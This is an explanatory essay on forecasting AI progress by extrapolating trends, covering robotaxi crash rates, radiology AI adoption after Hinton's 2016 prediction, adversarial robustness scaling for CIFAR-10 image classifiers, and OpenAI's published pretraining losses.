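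This apparent steady progress towards another nine is based on very few crashes. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, those four percentages correspond to about two, three, three and three crashes. Waymo drove more than 200 million additional miles with roughly one more serious crash, which is an excellent record. But even if the true rate had stayed constant, there would have been about a one in nine chance of the crashes being at least this concentrated in the early miles. Deaths are even rarer. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so even at the human rate, we would expect only three or four deaths over Waymo's total distance.

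Crashes with any injury are common enough to measure properly, and Waymo's rate has shown no further gain relative to human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for people, a reduction of 82 percent. The reduction was the same at 170 million and 220 million miles, and was 85 percent in an earlier analysis at 7.1 million miles. The methods and the mix of cities changed over that period, and a cumulative average responds slowly to recent improvements. There may also be a limit to how far the rate can fall. About half of the injury crashes that Waymo classified by type were front-to-rear collisions, and better software can do little about a driver who runs into the back of a stationary car.

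Minor collisions have recently become less frequent. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 201 collisions of any kind in the state in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, despite 18 percent more driving. The rate fell from about 10.3 to 6.0 per million miles. However, this is only one quarter's improvement, and it is much smaller than a tenfold reduction. Overall, the published data fit Karpathy's account no better than they fit an alternative in which Waymo reached a satisfactory rate early and then focused on expansion.

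Hubbard's figures also show a problem with the calculation from the 1995 drive. Waymo's cars stopped for help from a remote human assistant 161,824 times that quarter, or once every 206 miles. That is only about four times better than the invented figure of once every 50 miles for RALPH, yet Waymo's cars go about 90 million miles between crashes that cause serious injury. A request for help from a stopped car is much less dangerous than a van drifting out of its lane, so Waymo did not need to eliminate the situations its software couldn't handle, as long as the car recognised them and stopped safely. A forecaster who counted every human intervention as a failure would have overestimated how many nines a driverless service required.

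### Driverless services in late 2026

According to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), Waymo was operating in 14 US cities by September 2026. In California alone, it gave 1.53 million driverless rides that month, or about 357,000 a week. Still, growth has been slower than its early record implied. eWeek noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 and calculated that they could reach a million by early 2026. An estimate based on California's share of Waymo's mileage puts weekly rides at just under 600,000 in the second quarter of 2026, across the five areas in Waymo's safety data. A pause of more than two months in freeway driving, which ended in late July, may explain part of the shortfall.

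The safety comparison covers only part of driving. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The cars also travel only on roads the company has mapped in advance, Quartz (2026) reports. Karpathy's target is for people to no longer need a driving licence, and in October 2025 he said this was "not even near done". He pointed to the small number of cars, the high costs and the remote staff, but admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's operation.

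Tesla's approach is closer to ALVINN's. Since 2024, its driving software has relied on a network trained end to end to turn camera images into driving actions, largely by imitating human drivers. The company began robotaxi rides in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars and had more than 1,300 vehicles by December 2026, according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, wrote in August that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors after slow progress. Unsupervised mileage grew from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

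Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December, but Kothari could not establish whether that included supervised driving. Even if it was all unsupervised, human drivers would have had only about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, at the human crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark, so it is too early to say whether end-to-end learning has closed the gap. By October, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had begun evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

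### ImageNet and Hinton's forecast

The early gain behind the radiology forecast came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among five guesses. The best program's error rate fell from about 26 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2012, when a deep neural network (one with many layers) won for the first time. By 2015 it was 3.6 percent. The usual estimate of the human error rate, 5.1 percent, comes from a 2015 review of the contest by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues. It is based on one person, Karpathy, then a doctoral student, who labelled 1,500 images after practising on the categories.

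Going from 26 to 3.6 percent is a sevenfold reduction in error, which is less than the tenfold reduction needed to add one nine of reliability. It was enough to pass the human score because people make a mistake on about one image in 20. The result was a breakthrough in computer vision, but it gave little indication of how long machines would take to match people on tasks where people fail once in 100,000 attempts.

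Geoffrey Hinton had built the 2012 winner with two of his students. At a Toronto conference in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he allowed for ten years at most. According to The Decoder, he reasoned that a machine would gain much broader experience than any doctor. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has already run off a cliff but hasn't looked down.

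The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that software would take over diagnosis from images, a subject on which he was an expert. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on their other work, how hospitals work and how demand for scans would change. Gans found the argument compelling at the time and doesn't recall the other speakers objecting.

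Hinton later told Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images within a few years.

The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it would not have justified the advice. Training also takes so long that an error of a few years matters. A doctor who wrote in The New Republic after Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024 was in college when Hinton spoke, and was still in the second year of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Following the advice in 2016 would have reduced the supply of radiologists well into the 2020s.

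### Radiologists ten years later

Even the ten years Hinton allowed have now passed, and hospitals are short of radiologists. US residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high, according to a review by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes. Mousa puts average pay at $520,000 in 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $571,000. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply to rise by 26 percent over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

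*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) describes unfilled jobs in November 2026, including a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. The shortage suggests that demand for scans is strong, but it isn't direct evidence about Hinton's forecast, because technicians operate the scanners and don't interpret the images.

Radiologists do use AI. Lohr reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 1,000 medical AI applications by 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models across its departments. One of them measures the volume of a kidney and saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination. A radiologist who helped design it was happy to hand over the measuring but not the interpretation.

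The strongest trial evidence comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk, so that most needed only one radiologist to read them instead of the usual two. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this reduced the number of readings by 44 percent and found 29 percent more cancers. Follow-up results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. The large saving of labour on this single, well-defined question supports Hinton's view of the direction of change, although a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

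### Why replacement took longer

Much of a radiologist's work involves findings that are each uncommon. Most models look for one condition in one type of image, Mousa explains, so covering even a modest part of a day's work would take dozens of them, and their false alarms add up. If 20 models examine each scan, each wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy patients, and their errors are independent, 88 percent of healthy patients will get at least one false alarm, which someone has to check. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down for this reason.

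A model can also do well on one hospital's images and poorly on another's. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that it did worse on images from a hospital outside its training data. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Since some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, a network could improve its test score by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

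The same difficulty arises when cars move from highways to cities. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, argues that the company's supervised driving software now covers fewer miles per collision. City and other non-highway driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of its mileage in about a year. Crashes with airbag deployments rose by 186 percent off highways and 160 percent on them. Total mileage also grew, so those increases alone don't show that the software got worse. The changing mix of roads can also easily hide or reverse a trend in reliability.

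Radiologists probably kept their jobs mainly because their work includes tasks that image tests leave out. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time, according to Gans. They also supervise examinations, advise other doctors, talk to patients and teach. If software did all the diagnosis instantly, the remaining work would still take two-thirds of the time, so a department could handle at most 50 percent more patients with the same staff. A 50 percent rise in demand would use up the whole saving. Tests in other fields also leave out parts of the job. For example, code can pass its tests and still be rejected by a software project.

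Law and liability also slowed adoption. Mousa notes that a developer who retrains an approved model must get it approved again, which discourages the frequent updates that improved other AI systems. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many patients at once. For cars, regulation affects where companies operate. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. But Tesla had no robotaxi service even in Texas until 2025, so regulation alone can't explain why Musk's earlier predictions were wrong.

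Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their work looked unusually exposed to AI, so Gans argues that their survival should make people more confident that AI won't displace other workers. This conclusion seems too strong, because radiologists have mostly been competing with tools that answer one question at a time. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that some newer systems can draft a preliminary interpretation or suggest a diagnosis. Wu worries that trainees who rely on these systems may never learn enough to notice when the software is wrong.

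## Adversarial training: robust image classifiers since 2017

An image classifier can label almost every picture in a test correctly and still fail on nearly all of them after an attacker slightly changes the pixels. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. The attacker searches for these failures deliberately, whereas a self-driving car encounters its rare failures by chance. The main defence, adversarial training, raised accuracy under attack on a standard test from about 46 percent in 2017 to 75 percent in 2024. According to a scaling law published in 2024, matching human performance on this test would take roughly a billion times as much compute as the largest adversarial training run up to then.

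### Training against an attacker

The test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker may change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within that limit. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinary network that classified 94.78 percent of unaltered pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero.

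Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le 8/255} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $x$ is a picture with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, $y$ is its correct label, and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the picture. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the network's answer is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to make the loss as large as possible, and the defender chooses $\theta$ to keep the average of this worst-case loss small.

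Nobody can try every possible change, so training uses an approximate attack. One training step works like this:

1. Give each picture in the batch a random change within the limit.
2. Calculate whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. Move every value by 2 in the harmful direction, then pull back any that is more than 8 from the original.
3. Repeat the previous step several times. Mądry and colleagues made seven moves in all.
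4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, keeping their original labels.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-move attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

### The record since 2017

In early results, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits kept 89 percent accuracy under their strongest attack. Their CIFAR-10 network kept only 45.8 percent, which they called "far from satisfactory", but they expected larger networks to do better and concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach".

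Scores like these depend on the attack. The same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1 percent against an attack with one move, 50.0 percent with seven moves and 45.8 percent with twenty. Salvatore and colleagues point out that a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a stronger, undiscovered attack may exist. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts a picture as misclassified if any of them succeeds. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one network scored 51.31 percent against an older attack with 50 moves but only 42.43 percent against AutoAttack.

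The leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) scores its entries with AutoAttack, so they are comparable. The table lists some of the best results over the years. The 2017 network would probably score a little lower under AutoAttack, so the table slightly understates progress.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 45.8% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.5% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
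| 2021 | 66.6% | Extra photographs and a much larger network |
| 2023 | 70.7% | Synthetic pictures in place of extra photographs |
| April 2024 | 73.7% | More compute, and a better balance of data and network size |
| June 2024 | 75.3% | Processing after training |

The record rose by an average of 4.2 points a year between 2017 and June 2024. At that rate it would have passed 84 percent by July 2026 and reached 90 percent at the end of 2027. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 entries in July 2026 and found none from after 2024. The best score was still 75.28 percent. The stall may partly reflect a loss of interest in the benchmark.

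Forecasters had already been too optimistic. *AI forecasting two years in* describes a contest, begun in 2021, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters predicted 70.4 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for June 2022, but the best score was 66.6 percent.

Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Bunzel notes that the record holder gets 93.6 percent of them right, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 percent.

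### Data, network size and compute

Training data made a large difference. The WideResNet-28-10 design scored 59.5 percent in 2019 with extra photographs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports 67.3 percent for the same design with synthetic images from generators trained on CIFAR-10, though other improvements to training contributed to the gain. A much larger network, with 267 million parameters, reached 70.7 percent in 2023 using the same general method, so size seems to have added around three more points.

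That larger network was too large for the amount of data its developers used. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and scored 71.6 percent. With more compute, they then trained a network of 366 million parameters on 500 million samples and reached 73.7 percent.

The last improvement required almost no compute. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took that trained network and replaced any internal value close to its average with the average. These small variations carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. The change raised the score to 75.3 percent. It also blocks some of the gradients that most attacks rely on, which could make a network look safer than it is. However, AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't use gradients.

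Of the 4.6 points gained in 2024, about 0.9 came from a better balance of data and model size, 2.1 from a bigger training run, and 1.6 from processing after training. More than half of the gain came from better methods, and a curve fitted to one training recipe can't predict such gains.

### What the remaining gap would cost

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling law to networks of 6 to 316 million parameters, trained on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. For pictures as good as real ones, the law is

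$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training pictures. The last term is the floor. Poorer pictures raise it, to about 0.56 for the best generators they used.

They converted loss to robust accuracy with a straight line, $1.2575 - 0.7496L$. A loss of 0.48 gives a ceiling of 89.8 percent, and 0.56 gives about 84 percent. Training takes about $7822ND$ operations, so the formulas also give the best accuracy for any compute budget:

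| Training compute (operations) | Best existing synthetic pictures | Perfect synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 73% | 78% |
| $10^{22}$ | 76% | 81% |
| $10^{23}$ | 78% | 83% |
| $10^{24}$ | 79% | 84% |
| $10^{26}$ | 81% | 87% |
| $10^{30}$ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The 73.7 percent network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations. With existing pictures, the next tenfold increase in compute adds about 2.5 points, the one after that 1.9, and the third 1.4. Researchers with growing budgets could therefore set a new record every year or two, and the gap would seem to be closing steadily on a chart of scores against time, even though each gain would be smaller than the last and require ten times as much compute.

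Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance at sorting tiny pictures into ten classes would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is far more compute than any training run has used so far. If compute grew fourfold a year, a run of that size would be about 15 years away.

The estimate is very sensitive to the target. With perfect pictures, 85 percent takes about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations and 89 percent takes about $1.4 \times 10^{31}$, so four more points require roughly five million times as many operations. The human score that Bartoldson and colleagues measured, 90.46 percent, is slightly above the fitted ceiling, so the curve never reaches it. They also tried a second formula with a floor of 0.52, which implies a ceiling of about 87 percent.

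The law works well near the data it was fitted to. For the size and data of the 73.7 percent network, it predicts 73.6 percent. That prediction is for a weaker attack, which usually gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack, so the real error is about one point. But training that network took only six times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, so the law's success there does little to support the $10^{30}$ estimate.

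### Pictures that also mislead people

The ceiling could have been an artefact of the fit, so Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people could do better. Three members of their research group labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the 73.7 percent network. They got about 64 percent right on average, and each did at least 21 percent worse than on the unaltered versions. If people got all the other pictures right, their average accuracy overall would be 90.46 percent.

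Some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels. One attack turned a picture of a horse into something that people didn't recognise as a horse. The researchers classed 727 pictures as invalid, using answers from the three people and from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In 39 percent of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The benchmark counts the network's answer as a failure in such cases, although it is arguably a correct reading of the altered picture.

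The network was 26 points short of a perfect score but 17 points short of the human estimate, so more than a third of the apparent gap was probably impossible to close. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score to 79.5 percent and the human estimate to 96.5 percent, which still leaves the network 17 points behind.

The close match between the human score and the fitted ceiling is encouraging but deserves little weight. The human score comes from only three colleagues. The attack targeted the network, and people might do worse against changes designed to fool people. The result also depends on which network the attacker uses, since attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that mislead people more.

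Two later papers also question the size of change that the benchmark allows. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience, shown two altered pictures and a short list of classes, chose the same wrong answers as the model. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the earlier finding. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers could tell more than 80 percent of the time that a picture had been altered at the limit of 8, but did poorly with much smaller changes. People can notice a change without being misled by it, but a benchmark meant to test robustness to invisible changes would still need a lower limit, and scores from the current one would not carry over.

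### Attempts to get off the curve

No CIFAR-10 result so far appears to have beaten the scaling law. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review from October 2026, still gives 74 percent as the best result, with the same plateau near 90 percent and the same compute requirement of about $10^{30}$ operations. It also covers networks with certified robustness, which come with a proof that no change within the limit can alter the answer. These networks gain about 5 points with each doubling of the training data, a log-linear trend that, according to the review, probably cannot continue indefinitely.

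Improvements to the existing recipe have been small. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* describes a way to train a classifier using an image generator's internal representations as well as its images. On WideResNet-28-10, this raised robust accuracy from 67.31 to 67.86 percent.

Salvatore and colleagues suggest a more fundamental change. They collected pictures that a network confidently assigns to one class and measured how many independent directions those pictures vary in. Real pictures of a class vary in about 10 directions, while the pictures an ordinary network assigns to it vary in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, and most of those look like random noise to a person. Because the network assigns so many pictures to each class, nearly any picture is close to one that it assigns to a wrong class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower numbers,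 but even the best were at about 250. This correlation doesn't prove that reducing the number would make a network robust, but it gives researchers a new training goal, since none of the 18 networks was explicitly trained to reduce it.

Another approach is to use more compute when the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this made image-and-text models more resistant to strong attacks, provided their training had prepared them to use it. The gains required relatively little extra compute, but they came on different tasks, so they don't show that this approach can close the CIFAR-10 gap.

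Larger models also seem harder to fool in general. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attack success fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The formula has no floor, so it implausibly predicts that attack success would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters. The attacks were also easier, such as random changes and geometric masks, and didn't involve searching for each network's weaknesses.

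Defending text classifiers can take a manageable amount of compute when the target is less strict. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the compute needed to bring attack success on these classifiers down to 10 percent. On two tasks, this compute grew with scale to the power of 0.35 and 0.40, so larger models needed less compute for defence relative to their scale. In one case, no classifier of any size reached the target after training against a weaker attack.

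## Pretraining loss: predictions from small runs and the break in 2026

Extrapolation has probably worked best on pretraining loss. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted the final loss of its language model GPT-4 from runs that used 10,000 times less compute. Bartoldson and colleagues could check their law for image classifiers at only six times the compute of their largest fitted run. But a prediction like OpenAI's applies to only one training recipe. OpenAI's loss barely improved for almost three years after GPT-4, then fell quickly in 2026. A forecaster who extrapolates from the slow period gets a date about three years later than one who extrapolates from the fast period.

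### Predicting GPT-4's loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a loss. At each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

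$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_i$ is the probability of the correct token at position $i$. Researchers also call the loss the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of about 0.92.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models trained by the same method. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the smaller models' losses. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the curve. OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data.

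OpenAI extended its fitted curve across four tenfold increases, whereas the scaling laws that Lourie and colleagues fitted to tiny language models were reliable across only about one. OpenAI benefited from predicting loss, which is averaged over a great many tokens and so is less noisy than most benchmark scores, and from being able to hold the recipe fixed from the smallest run to the largest. The case is good evidence that such accuracy is possible, but weaker evidence that it is usual, partly because OpenAI announced the prediction only after it had succeeded and might not have mentioned a failure. The company also withheld GPT-4's compute, so nobody outside it can repeat the fit.

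OpenAI had more trouble predicting abilities. It tried HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using the formula

$$-\,\text{mean}\,\ln(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. Nobody can estimate it for a problem that the small models never solve, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and predicted GPT-4's result on each group by extrapolating from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for most other groups were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

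On another test, called hindsight neglect, extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a decline. The test describes a bet and its result and asks whether the bet was a good decision. A sound bet sometimes loses, so a model has to ignore the result and look at the odds. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

### How a better recipe changed the law

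Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss was proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced loss by about 11 percent. They also calculated that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

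Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues noticed that their laws couldn't all hold indefinitely. One law gave the lowest loss a model could reach with a given amount of text. Their rule for allocating compute added text so slowly that the compute law would eventually predict a loss below that limit. They estimated that the two laws would start to conflict at a little under $10^{24}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the trend had to break down by then.

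DeepMind was already close to that scale in 2021, when it described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The next year, Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they fitted the law

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

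where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink at similar rates, so Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and text about equally. With ten times the compute, a developer should roughly triple both.

They tested this advice by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on nearly five times as much text. Training compute is about $6ND$ operations, so the two runs cost nearly the same. The formula shows how much of each model's loss came from its limited size and how much from its limited data:

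| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss due to size | Loss due to data | Total with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla also scored over 7 points higher than Gopher on MMLU. According to the formula, a developer who kept following the 2020 rule would have needed nearly eight times Gopher's compute to match Chinchilla's loss. The 2020 paper correctly predicted that loss would fall smoothly, but a forecaster who relied on its rule would have overestimated the compute needed for further progress.

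The error came partly from how the researchers had set up their small runs. Training usually makes large adjustments to a model at first and small ones near the end. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that the 2020 experiments had used the same schedule of adjustments for runs of every length, which made training on less text look worse than it was. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to other causes. The 2020 paper had left out the compute used by a model's final layer, warmed up small models for too long, and used settings that didn't suit them. These affect small models more than large ones, so they change the slope of the fitted line, and the error grows as a forecaster extends it.

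In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data behind the 2022 law from a published chart, refitted the same formula and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. Under the new fit, unlimited compute could lower Chinchilla's loss by only about 0.16, compared with about 0.25 under the original.

### Gains from data and from model design

Developers have kept changing the recipe since then, mostly without publishing the details. Patel and Han (2026) estimated the value of the public changes between 2019 and 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models using different combinations of the two, with up to $10^{19}$ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

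At the largest compute budget, six years of improvements to the data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of changes to the model and its training had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44 times, or nearly a doubling each year. A scaling law fitted to the 2019 recipe would not have predicted any of this gain.

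Applying this ratio to the leading models is risky. Gopher's training run was about 50,000 times larger than the largest run in the experiment. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. They also argue that the main benefit of new model designs was making very large runs possible, by preventing failures that don't occur in small ones. An experiment at $10^{19}$ operations can't measure that benefit.

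If data is still the main source of progress, a forecaster has to ask whether the supply will last. The internet isn't growing fast enough to sustain it, and developers can filter a fixed collection only so many times. Patel and Han did not test whether text written by models can make up the difference. They do report a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could speed up the search for better data just by trying many mixtures and measuring the results.

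### OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. In the accompanying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts each loss $L$ into a typical probability for the correct token, $e^{-L}$.

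| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Loss fell very unevenly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model released between them, had a lower loss. Sustained improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and loss fell by a very large amount between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

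In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. The second begins in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio is fragile because the first slope is so close to zero that a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. METR has since given a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A straight line also describes the early years poorly. A fall of 0.022 a year from late 2022 to February 2026 adds up to about 0.07, but GPT-4 alone was 0.08 below GPT-3.5. OpenAI seems to have made one large step, stayed near that level for almost three years, and then started to improve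 again.

If the target is 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, the gap from 0.76 is 0.07. The table measures time from November 2026 and adds a third rate, the average since GPT-4's release in March 2023, assuming OpenAI reached 0.76 in about October 2026.

| Assumed rate | Fall per year | Time to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line, up to February 2026 | 0.022 | 3.2 years | Early 2030 |
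| Average since GPT-4 | 0.042 | 1.7 years | Mid-2028 |
| Second line, since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | Spring 2027 |

Even if the recent rate continues, five months is a rough estimate. The wait would be ten months at four times 0.022 and four months at ten times 0.022. The second line also covers only nine months of models.

Pachocki writes that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If those advances depend on reaching the 0.68 to 0.70 range, progress would have to stay close to the 2026 rate for them to come that soon.

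### Could more compute explain the break?

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from larger runs and how much from a better recipe.

The power law at least limits what more compute could have done. If a developer keeps the same recipe and multiplies compute by $g$ every year, the loss falls at a yearly rate of

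$$\alpha \ln g\,(L - E)$$

For the loss to fall 7.1 times faster at about the same loss, $\ln g$ has to be 7.1 times larger. A developer who had been increasing compute fourfold a year would have to increase it nearly 19,000-fold a year, which is impossible. But if pretraining compute had been growing by only 30 percent a year, the new rate would be a little over sixfold a year, which a large company could manage for a while.

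So larger runs can explain the break only if OpenAI had hardly been increasing its pretraining compute before 2026. Otherwise the recipe must have improved. It could easily be that compute had hardly been growing and the recipe also improved.

### Delayed work arriving together

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, very close to the February break in METR's fit. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated research and spare compute in a few quick steps. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which was enough time for another very large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one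 takes three or four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that others should have to beat. It fits the long plateau and the timing of the break, and it doesn't require a permanent change in the pace of research. If it is right, the 2026 slope is a poor guide to 2027, because OpenAI can use up a backlog only once. The average since GPT-4 would be a better guide, and it gives a date in mid-2028.

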